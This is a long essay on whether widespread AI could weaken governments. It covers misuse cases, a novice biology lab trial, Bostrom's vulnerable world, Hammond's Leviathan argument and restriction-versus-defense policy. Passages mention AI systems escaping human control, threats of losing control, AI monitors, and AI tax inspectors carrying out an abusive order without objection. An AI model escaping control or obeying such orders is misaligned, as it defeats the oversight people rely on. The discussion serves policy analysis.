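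The attacks remained simple. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Stabbings were the most common type, with 15 cases. The 22 completed attacks killed six people, one more than in 2024. Arrests for terrorist offenses rose from 449 to 486. These numbers show no sign that AI has had a large effect, but they are too small to rule out a smaller one.

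Planning with digital tools can also expose the planner. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a public figure, and their internet searches led the police to them. A developer can detect similar questions put to its chatbot, but not those put to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

AI makes propaganda cheap to produce, but it doesn't guarantee an audience. Anthropic investigated a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for paying clients, yet few real people appear to have responded. The influence operations Anthropic describes that reached the most people relied on state media with radio and television stations, so here too governments had an advantage over radical groups.

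The closest match to RAND's radicals is a French-speaking activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026. The activist attacked 42 organizations connected with European politics, including parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14. They then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks and published a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement by name. The database had tens of millions of entries, including health identifiers. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. A few years ago, it would probably have taken a team. The campaign seriously violated many people's privacy and could expose them to violence, but it did not stop any government from functioning.

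### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The most serious fear about radical groups is that AI will help them build weapons that can kill thousands of people. The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, which Choussat cites. In the early 1990s the cult had money, thousands of followers and its own laboratories, and some members had studied chemistry or biology at good universities.

The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo spent several years trying to make biological weapons. Their releases in and around Tokyo are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax they sprayed in 1993 was a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals.

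The cult had more success with chemistry. Its chemists made the nerve agent sarin for the subway attack, which killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The cult had built a plant to produce sarin by the ton, but the plant never worked as intended, and the batch used in the subway was small and impure.

Choussat's claim that AI could have supplied the missing knowledge is plausible for the anthrax, since an expert adviser might have noticed the mistake. It is less convincing for the sarin plant, because the cult had a trained chemist and still could not turn a laboratory process into an industrial one. Aum was also secretive and authoritarian, so its scientists may have been reluctant to admit failure to their leader, and better advice would not necessarily have solved that problem.

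### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to AI.

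The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus used in the tasks does not cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The researchers and the forecasters they consulted had expected far more.

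| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

The two groups differed by only one success, so the trial does not show that AI was useless. The ratio of their success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

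The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, but they decided to do this after seeing the results, so it counts for less than the main analysis. The model suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. Its estimate for completing the whole three-task sequence is only 1.3 times as likely, compared with the nearly threefold increase suggested by multiplying 1.4 by itself for three tasks.

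The AI group did get further, with higher success rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

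AI was least useful for tasks that required exact details. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

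### What the trial leaves open

The most obvious limitation is the models that participants used. They started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer errors in biology and people are getting better at using them. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give this assurance about its current models and has put stricter limits on them.

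The students in the trial also worked alone, whereas Aum had a group of trained scientists. An expert can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may help a trained biologist more than it helped these students. But a radical group would have to find equipment and materials and connect all the steps, obstacles that the researchers had removed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an organized group with some scientific training, the kind that came closest in the past.

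Anthropic has reported five cases of possible biological misuse, but the people involved were working scientists, some with government funding, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Its closest case of what may be a nonstate group developing a serious weapon involves a cell in northern Yemen, an area largely controlled by the Houthi movement. The cell used Claude to write rocket guidance software. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. It was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, so it probably had far greater resources than a small radical group.

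### Which groups fit the scenario

Of these three groups, criminals best fit the Wild Frontier scenario. Many separate criminal groups have acquired similar abilities within about a year, each for its own profit. A single operator can now attack dozens of organizations at once. Companies are adopting AI widely, but the labor data do not show the abrupt automation that RAND describes. Radical groups have used AI for propaganda, research and at least one large theft of political data, but there is no public evidence that any of them has used it to build a mass-casualty weapon.

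This order probably reflects what each activity requires besides AI. A data thief needs little more than a computer and a badly protected victim. A company has to reorganize its work, and a group that wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory and people with hands-on experience. As long as these requirements differ so much, the disruptions are likely to reach governments at different times, while RAND's scenario depends on them arriving together. AI that could reorganize a company or guide a beginner through an experiment would make these requirements less unequal.

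## Two arguments about what cheap, powerful technology does to states

Criminals and radicals have harmed many people with AI, but they have not visibly weakened a government. Pavel and colleagues expect states in the Wild Frontier to run short of resources, but don't explain how. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the policy researcher Samuel Hammond each describe a possible mechanism. Bostrom considers a world in which a few malicious people can each cause a catastrophe, while Hammond considers one in which millions of people use AI lawfully and their government fails to keep up.

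### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented if it turns out to be one.

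In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Officials could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities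 raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom generalizes from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

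### What makes the world vulnerable

Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital interests conflict.
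3. **Diverse motives.** Many people act mainly out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. They survive this because a murderer usually kills very few people. The same failure rate would be intolerable if each murderer could destroy a city.

How dangerous a technology is depends on how much harm it can do and how easy it is to use. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo would be far more dangerous. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. No known crime committed with AI comes close to either case.

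### How risk grows with the number of actors

Deterrence works on most people, but Bostrom's argument concerns the few it does not work on. As more people gain a destructive capability, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will use it. If *n* actors each have a chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of one another, then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of actors | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.05% chance |
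| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true value of *p*, but they show why a government might tolerate a technology that ten laboratories have and fear it once ten thousand groups have it. To keep the total risk at 1 percent with a thousand actors, each actor's chance would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

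The formula assumes that each actor's chance of causing a disaster is independent of the others'. This is probably false for AI, because many groups would be using the same few models. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model can help make a weapon. If it can, each of a thousand actors has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster with it, and if it can't, none has any chance. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster drops from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

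However, the disasters would then happen together. The expected number is one in both cases, but the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million with independent actors and about 5 percent with the shared model. The total risk can therefore be lower than the simple formula implies, while RAND's scenario, in which governments face many disruptions at once, is far more likely.

Actors can also influence each other directly. Bostrom expects the first attack with a new weapon to give other people the idea. A failed attack can make later attacks less likely if it shows the police what to look for.

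The formula also assumes that every actor is equally likely to cause harm, but the thousandth group to obtain a technology may be very different from the first ten. If almost all the newcomers are companies that want to sell software, they add much less risk than the table suggests. A few more groups like Aum Shinrikyo could add more risk than thousands of ordinary firms.

### Four possible remedies

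Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technological development. He rejects a general halt as unrealistic and harmful enough to be a catastrophe in itself, but he supports slowing particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

The second remedy is to change people's motives so that fewer of them want to cause destruction. Bostrom expects little from this because nobody knows how few destructive people it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests treating each power of ten for that number as roughly equally likely. If the plausible range spans four powers of ten, halving the number of destructive people moves only 0.3 of a power of ten along it (log10 2 ≈ 0.3), so the risk falls by 0.3/4, or 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 percent. Halving *p* has a larger effect in some rows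 of the table because the table treats the danger from each actor as known.

The third remedy is extremely effective preventive policing, and the fourth is effective global governance. Bostrom thinks only these two offer general protection, and some dangers require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

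Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 percent of global economic output. AI makes this affordable because it replaces the millions of people who would otherwise have to watch the recordings.

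### Objections to preventive policing

Bostrom accepts the objection that a government could use such a system to crush its opponents. He warns that even an unused system would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it, and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. But the safeguards depend on the bodies staying independent, and a government that controls the police and the cameras is well placed to put pressure on them.

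Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system, because the system takes many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He also points out that the superpowers lived with an obvious risk of nuclear annihilation for decades during the Cold War and achieved only limited disarmament. His argument is good if the danger comes from a sudden discovery, but weaker if capabilities spread gradually, because governments can then observe the first attempts and respond.

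The authorities would also imprison some innocent people by mistake. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a country of 100 million people would have 100 such people. He believes that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That would mean at most 10,000 innocent prisoners, or one citizen in 10,000. If the authorities wrongly condemned one in 1,000, they would imprison 100,000 innocent people. Human officers could check the alarms, but they would have very few real plotters to learn from.

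Surveillance of citizens does not restrain governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on those states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A state strong enough to stop every terrorist could be more dangerous to its neighbors.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an early reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's case depends on the first point. He says the argument for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he gives no probability. He also declines to judge whether surveillance would be desirable once people have weighed everything else.

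### The narrow corridor

Bostrom also describes a kind of vulnerability that requires no malice. In a severe version of climate change, for example, many people each do slight damage because it benefits them, and the combined damage is catastrophic. Hammond's argument is similar, except that the many small actions wear down the government.

Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) is a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the idea at greater length. It defines AGI slightly differently from RAND, as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

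Both works borrow their framework from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The book calls the state "Leviathan", as Thomas Hobbes did. Leviathan is absent where the state is too weak to keep order or provide services, and despotic where it is so strong that society can't restrain it. Free societies occupy the narrow corridor between the two, where the state is capable but society can control it.

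*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the book's examples, which include the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent Leviathan and China and Iran as despotic ones. Britain and the United States have "shackled" Leviathans, in which state and society have grown strong together. Colombia has a "Paper Leviathan", a state with far less capacity than its laws suggest.

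Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. State and society both keep trying to gain power, and the right balance differs from country to country, so one country can't simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also upset the balance. Industrialization brought workers together in factories, for example, which made mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social insurance and recognizing trade unions.

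AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, because it helps governments watch people and also helps people evade them. Hammond expects democratic governments to lose ground overall because AI is spreading faster through private companies than through public agencies, and because constitutional rights restrict what governments may do with it but usually don't bind companies. If AI could detect lies reliably, for instance, the American government still could not force defendants to testify against themselves, while an employer could secretly analyze a recording of a worker's face.

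The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hammond compares AI to the printing press, which helped people organize against the established order and contributed to civil wars, including England's in the 1640s. But he says the upheaval eventually produced the modern nation-state, which was stronger than what came before. He also cites a study that found that railroads and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy grow in the nineteenth century, because politicians could supervise distant officials more easily. AI also makes supervision easier, so by this precedent the state could grow.

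Speed may be the important difference between the printing press and AGI. About two centuries passed between the invention of the press and the English Civil War. In a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said he expected a comparable transition with AGI, but a much faster one.

### How lawful use could overload a government

Hammond's third essay gives a timeline of what happens if the U.S. government hardly adapts. In this scenario, human-level AI arrives around 2029, and the strain on agencies and courts is worst between 2032 and 2035. The 2029 date comes from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which Choussat's price forecast also relies on, so neither forecast is independent evidence for the other.

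Hackers can disable a website with a denial-of-service attack, sending it more requests than it can answer. Hammond expects something similar to happen to public agencies, even if no one intends it. With AI, writing a complaint, an application or a lawsuit takes almost no effort, while an official still has to spend time on each one. In this scenario, automated lobbyists flood Congress with emails, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. Because people have a right to petition and to sue, a government cannot simply block the requests.

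An office that keeps up with its cases can fail within months if AI increases the number it receives, even if every request is legitimate. Suppose an office can handle 1,000 cases a week and receives 950. If AI raises the number to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after a year a new applicant waits about five weeks. If AI instead doubles the original number to 1,900, the wait after a year is about 47 weeks.

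**Enforcement.** In Hammond's forecast, regulators lose track of the economy and enforce only a small fraction of their rules. The Food and Drug Administration falls behind on reviewing new medicines, so patients buy them on gray markets. Bullock and colleagues add that people can use AI to create complicated financial structures or false identities, and that billions of AI agents acting for their owners may hide wrongdoing by sheer volume. They describe an arms race, since governments also gain better tools for seeing through this complexity. Electronic payments, for example, have helped India suppress its black markets, while cryptocurrencies have opened new ways to launder money.

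In the America Hammond describes, the agencies and rules still exist, but officials cannot apply the rules. That is closer to the book's Paper Leviathan than to an absent state. Such a decline would be hard to notice because the laws and organization charts would not change.

Hammond expects tax revenue to fall as income shifts from wages to capital, AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated, and the tax authority audits a shrinking share of returns. But Hammond also expects the economy to grow by more than 5 percent a year in the second half of the 2030s. After ten years of 5 percent growth, an economy is 1.63 times as large, so a government would collect less money than before only if taxes' share of the economy fell by more than 39 percent. A legislature could also raise taxes on capital.

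Rising costs may be a more serious problem. Hammond expects teaching, nursing and policing to become relatively expensive, because productivity grows faster in the rest of the economy. Local governments would have to pay more for the same services or automate them.

People dissatisfied with public services turn to private ones. Companies settle disputes through private arbitration, families leave state schools, and neighborhoods buy their own drones and facial-recognition cameras. After 2040, some cities become company towns with checkpoints, and much of the country outside them is lawless. People in these towns are not necessarily freer, because companies now monitor them.

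Hammond's example of this shift is the taxi trade. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years, and he argues that Uber and its competitors took over driver regulation from a public commission. But the city regained some control in 2018, when it capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. A government can also buy a service from a company and remain in charge. Hammond notes that rich countries usually privatize their airports, and those countries are not weak states.

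The essay is a forecast and contains no measurements of these effects. Researchers could look for them in court waiting times, audit rates and the number of applications an agency receives. The request channel is the easiest to believe, since it requires only that requests be easy to write and that offices be slow to process them. The last stage is much more speculative, because an American government that still had an army would have to let cities and militias take over its territory.

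### How AI could make a state despotic

Hammond expects governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty to be tempted by totalitarian controls, and so they may leave the corridor on the other side. His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which 19 people killed nearly 3,000. The US government responded with surveillance powers and airport checks that outlasted the fear of terrorism. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year.

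AI can also make a state more intrusive without anyone planning it. Legislators write many laws assuming that the police will overlook minor violations, but Bullock and colleagues warn of "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring lets officials punish every small offense. In 2022, Tesla had to recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, as human drivers often do. Strict enforcement might at least push legislators to repeal bad laws.

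Replacing officials with AI could remove another limit on power. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, imagines a data center full of AI tax inspectors. If a president told them to go after political opponents, they would not resign or leak the order to a newspaper. Automation that helps an overloaded tax office keep up with its work could therefore also make the office easier to use for persecution.

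### Where the arguments agree, and what could break the choice

Both arguments end with a choice between a state that fails and a state that intrudes on everyone. Bostrom's proposed protection, near-total surveillance, closely resembles Hammond's despotic Leviathan. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock presents the same dilemma as a matter of speed. Bad actors can outmaneuver governments that adopt AI too slowly, but adopting it too quickly and without safeguards makes AI surveillance possible.

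The arguments rest on different assumptions, though. Bostrom's assumes a technology that lets very few people do enormous harm, and it depends little on how well the courts work. Hammond's assumes only ordinary AI and a slow government. Better safeguards against weapons would therefore address Bostrom's concern but leave the courts just as overloaded, and faster courts would not stop a pandemic.

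Hammond forecasts that by 2040 countries will have divided into police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with capable digital governments like Estonia's. The open societies avoid the other two outcomes by using the same AI as everybody else. In the queue example, an office that used AI to double its output to 2,000 cases a week would have no backlog, even with twice as many requests.

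Bullock and colleagues describe how this could work for taxes. The U.S. tax authority audits an unusually large share of poor families who claim a wage subsidy, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check automatically. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich and treat minor errors by the poor more sensibly. This would counter the evasion that Hammond predicts and make the system fairer.

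Governments have legal power as well as technology. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that existing American laws appear to be enough for the government to take control of AGI as a security technology, if it takes AGI's potential seriously. This weakens the assumption that states will stand by while others overtake them. The argument applies less to models that people have already downloaded, and a government that seized control of AGI would move closer to the despotic outcome.

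A government can have the technology and still use it poorly. Bullock and colleagues report on a tax department that tried out an AI model for finding fraudulent firms. The model found firms that inspectors confirmed didn't exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for doing so. In 2023 the U.S. government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI across its agencies, but most of them organized data or supported human decisions. Governments may still be able to adapt, but these examples suggest that the delay comes from how they are organized, which better models will not fix by themselves.

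A capable government would still need a society able to restrain it. Barak observes that courts and legislatures have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive branch they are supposed to check, and he wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong models. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector. Officials could also trust it with more secrets, because they could erase its memory afterwards. Wide access to AI weakens the state in Hammond's forecast, but it could also help keep a stronger state under control.

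Some technologies could make the choice less stark. Privacy-enhancing methods, such as analysis of encrypted data, might let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing their other data. Barak proposes AI monitors that look for dangerous uses of AI and report only what strict rules allow. If this worked, a state could prevent more harm without knowing much more about its citizens. But a government could change the rules for what the monitors report.

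### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak reviews several ways AI could go very badly, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, and a seizure of power by a few people. If things do go badly, he guesses the cause will be a "hot mess" of many individually survivable failures that add up to a disaster, rather than any one of these alone. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the parties had intended.

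The failures he lists include minor AI accidents that frighten the public, growing inequality, disinformation, and abrupt swings between rapid deployment and restriction. Nuclear powers might also fear that AI will soon make their weapons useless, and so be tempted to use them first.

In his example, people blame AI for widespread job losses and oppose new data centers. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The U.S. government panics and restricts new models to national security and to research inside the laboratories. Rumors spread about how powerful these models are becoming, and China starts a secret program of its own. Both sides act out of fear of each other, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

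This example resembles the Wild Frontier because several kinds of disruption happen close together, but proliferation plays a smaller part. A terrorist group has access to AI, and the trouble gets much worse when the government takes access away from everyone else. The example ends in a war between strong states, without a general loss of state power. It also differs from Bostrom's argument because no single attack is large enough to devastate civilization. The damage comes from people's reactions to each failure, which make the next one more likely.

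The specific example is improbable, as Barak would presumably agree, since he calls it a rough outline. If each of its about seven steps had an even chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of less than 1 percent. But his claim is about the whole category of such sequences, which is hard to test because he defines it as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". Almost any disaster with several causes would count, so he unsurprisingly finds this category the most likely.

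Barak is more optimistic about defense than Bostrom or Hammond. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs, and partly because hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install updates and monitor their networks around the clock. Cheap AI could fix the bugs, install the updates and monitor the networks. He concedes that attackers may adopt it sooner, and he is less sure that it will favor defenders against biological weapons. He also argues that if well-intentioned actors have much more computing power and use it wisely, they can win many contests that now favor the attacker.

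Barak also expects economic growth to help, because it could pay for a stronger safety net while the government reduced its deficit. Hammond expects the tax base to shrink instead, and who is right depends partly on whether governments manage to tax the growth. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. His main worry about policy is that a measure against one danger can make another worse, as the restriction on new models does in his example.

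## Restricting access or strengthening defenses

Some people who worry about AI proliferation want governments to keep powerful AI away from dangerous people, while others want them to make society harder to harm, whoever has the AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* calls the second approach adaptation and defines it as lowering the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. A government can do some of both, but the two approaches conflict over open-weight models because these help both attackers and defenders.

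### Why attackers might gain more than defenders

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue for restricting access. They are concerned about rival states, AI systems that escape human control, and "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think governments can deter a rival superpower, but rogue actors are less predictable, so governments have to limit what these groups can do.

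Their rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses depends on the offense–defense balance. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe, governments should limit its spread. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they consider it debatable whether to limit its spread.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic before anyone develops a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure.

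Infrastructure is vulnerable because of "patch lag", the delay between the release of a software fix and its installation. Power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years or decades. Some cannot stop operating for an update, some use software from a company that no longer exists, and some have other equipment that works only with the old version. Operators have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they have overlooked. The physical damage can also outlast the attack, since a burned-out transformer may take years to replace.

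Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, give a more general reason to expect attackers to have an advantage: defenders have to coordinate with each other, while attackers mostly don't. But they regard AI itself as neutral, since the same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on who has access, how the developer released it and what safeguards exist.

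The cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and its biological weapons still failed. This makes it a weaker historical example than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They describe the cult as having limited expertise and conclude that a similar group with AI could do far more damage.

### Securing chips, weights and deployed models

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the recipient of each chip, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips in a building and check that owners had scrapped any chips they declared obsolete.

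The chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known points, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its built-in software could shut it down if it crossed a forbidden border or nobody renewed its authorization. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

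Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect model weights against terrorists and against employees who believe that AI should be free. They do not think companies can keep out a superpower. Doing so could take years and would mean removing researchers from China, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. They think releasing weights publicly could be much worse than a rival state stealing them, because terrorists could then get the weights too. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any AI that equals an expert virologist.

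They propose several layers of protection for models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check both questions and answers. Scientists who needed hazardous information would have to prove their identity. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its system to build a weapon of mass destruction.

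These layers protect only closed models, so the ban on publication is the most important part of the program, and it may already be late. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some leading systems already beat experts on virology tests in early 2025, and open models tend to catch up within months. The laboratory trial with novices suggests such tests overstate how much practical help a model gives. Governments could instead base the limit on practical help, but they would have to agree on how to measure it.

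### When rivals have a reason to cooperate

A terrorist needs only one careless supplier, so restrictions on AI have to cover both the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the two countries to deter each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each would threaten sabotage, such as hacking data centers, if the other tried to use AI to dominate the world. This deterrence works only while there are few actors. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that clear threats achieve little if extremists have large stocks of chips, as they could in the Wild Frontier.

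Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), uses game theory to analyze when the two countries would cooperate. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by acting against the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the conflict worse. The result can change when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

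An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose sabotage by either country makes terrorists more likely to get AI, and this added risk lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points.

| Choices | Payoffs without the shared risk (U.S., China) | Payoffs with the shared risk (U.S., China) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2.5, −0.5 |
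| Only China sabotages | 1, 4 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| Both sabotage | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

Each country would gain a point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, but the shared risk turns that gain into a loss of half a point. The risk builds up over time, so a loss of only 0.15 points a year reaches 1.5 in a decade. A government that plans ten years ahead may therefore cooperate when one that plans for the next election would not.

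If AI will reach terrorists whatever the two governments do, cooperation no longer reduces the risk, and the payoffs return to those in the first column. Root's model also includes only the two governments, although the companies that publish open-weight models make their own decisions.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in the dialogue consider whether their governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by nonstate actors.

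### MIRI's case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, recommends stricter controls than Hendrycks and colleagues do. It proposes that countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would eventually use it to halt frontier AI development until researchers understood how to continue safely, which might take decades.

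The agenda compares this plan with three others: a race by the U.S. government to control AI, mutual threats of sabotage, and a "Light-Touch" approach that leaves development to private companies. It rates the risk of misuse as high only under the Light-Touch approach, where MIRI expects companies to publish very capable models. The other three plans are all rated low, so MIRI's preference for a halt must come from other dangers, above all loss of control over AI. Proliferation also adds to that danger, because widely available AI that can do AI research would let more groups work at the frontier, and more of them would have to agree to stop.

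Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because, they argue, armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and neither side would trust the other to comply without a way to verify it. MIRI's team would build the means of verification first. It also doubts that threats of sabotage would keep the situation stable, because each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in.

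A halt would do little about the models people have already downloaded. The cost of training similar ones would also keep falling unless the halt covered research on algorithms and chips.

### The case against restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with slow adoption and people still in control, and they do not expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly.

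One of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections is that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A marketer and a fraudster may use identical words to ask for a persuasive email. To avoid helping any criminals, a model would have to refuse every suspicious request, which would make it useless to honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the fraud later, with email filters, safer browsers and staff training. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

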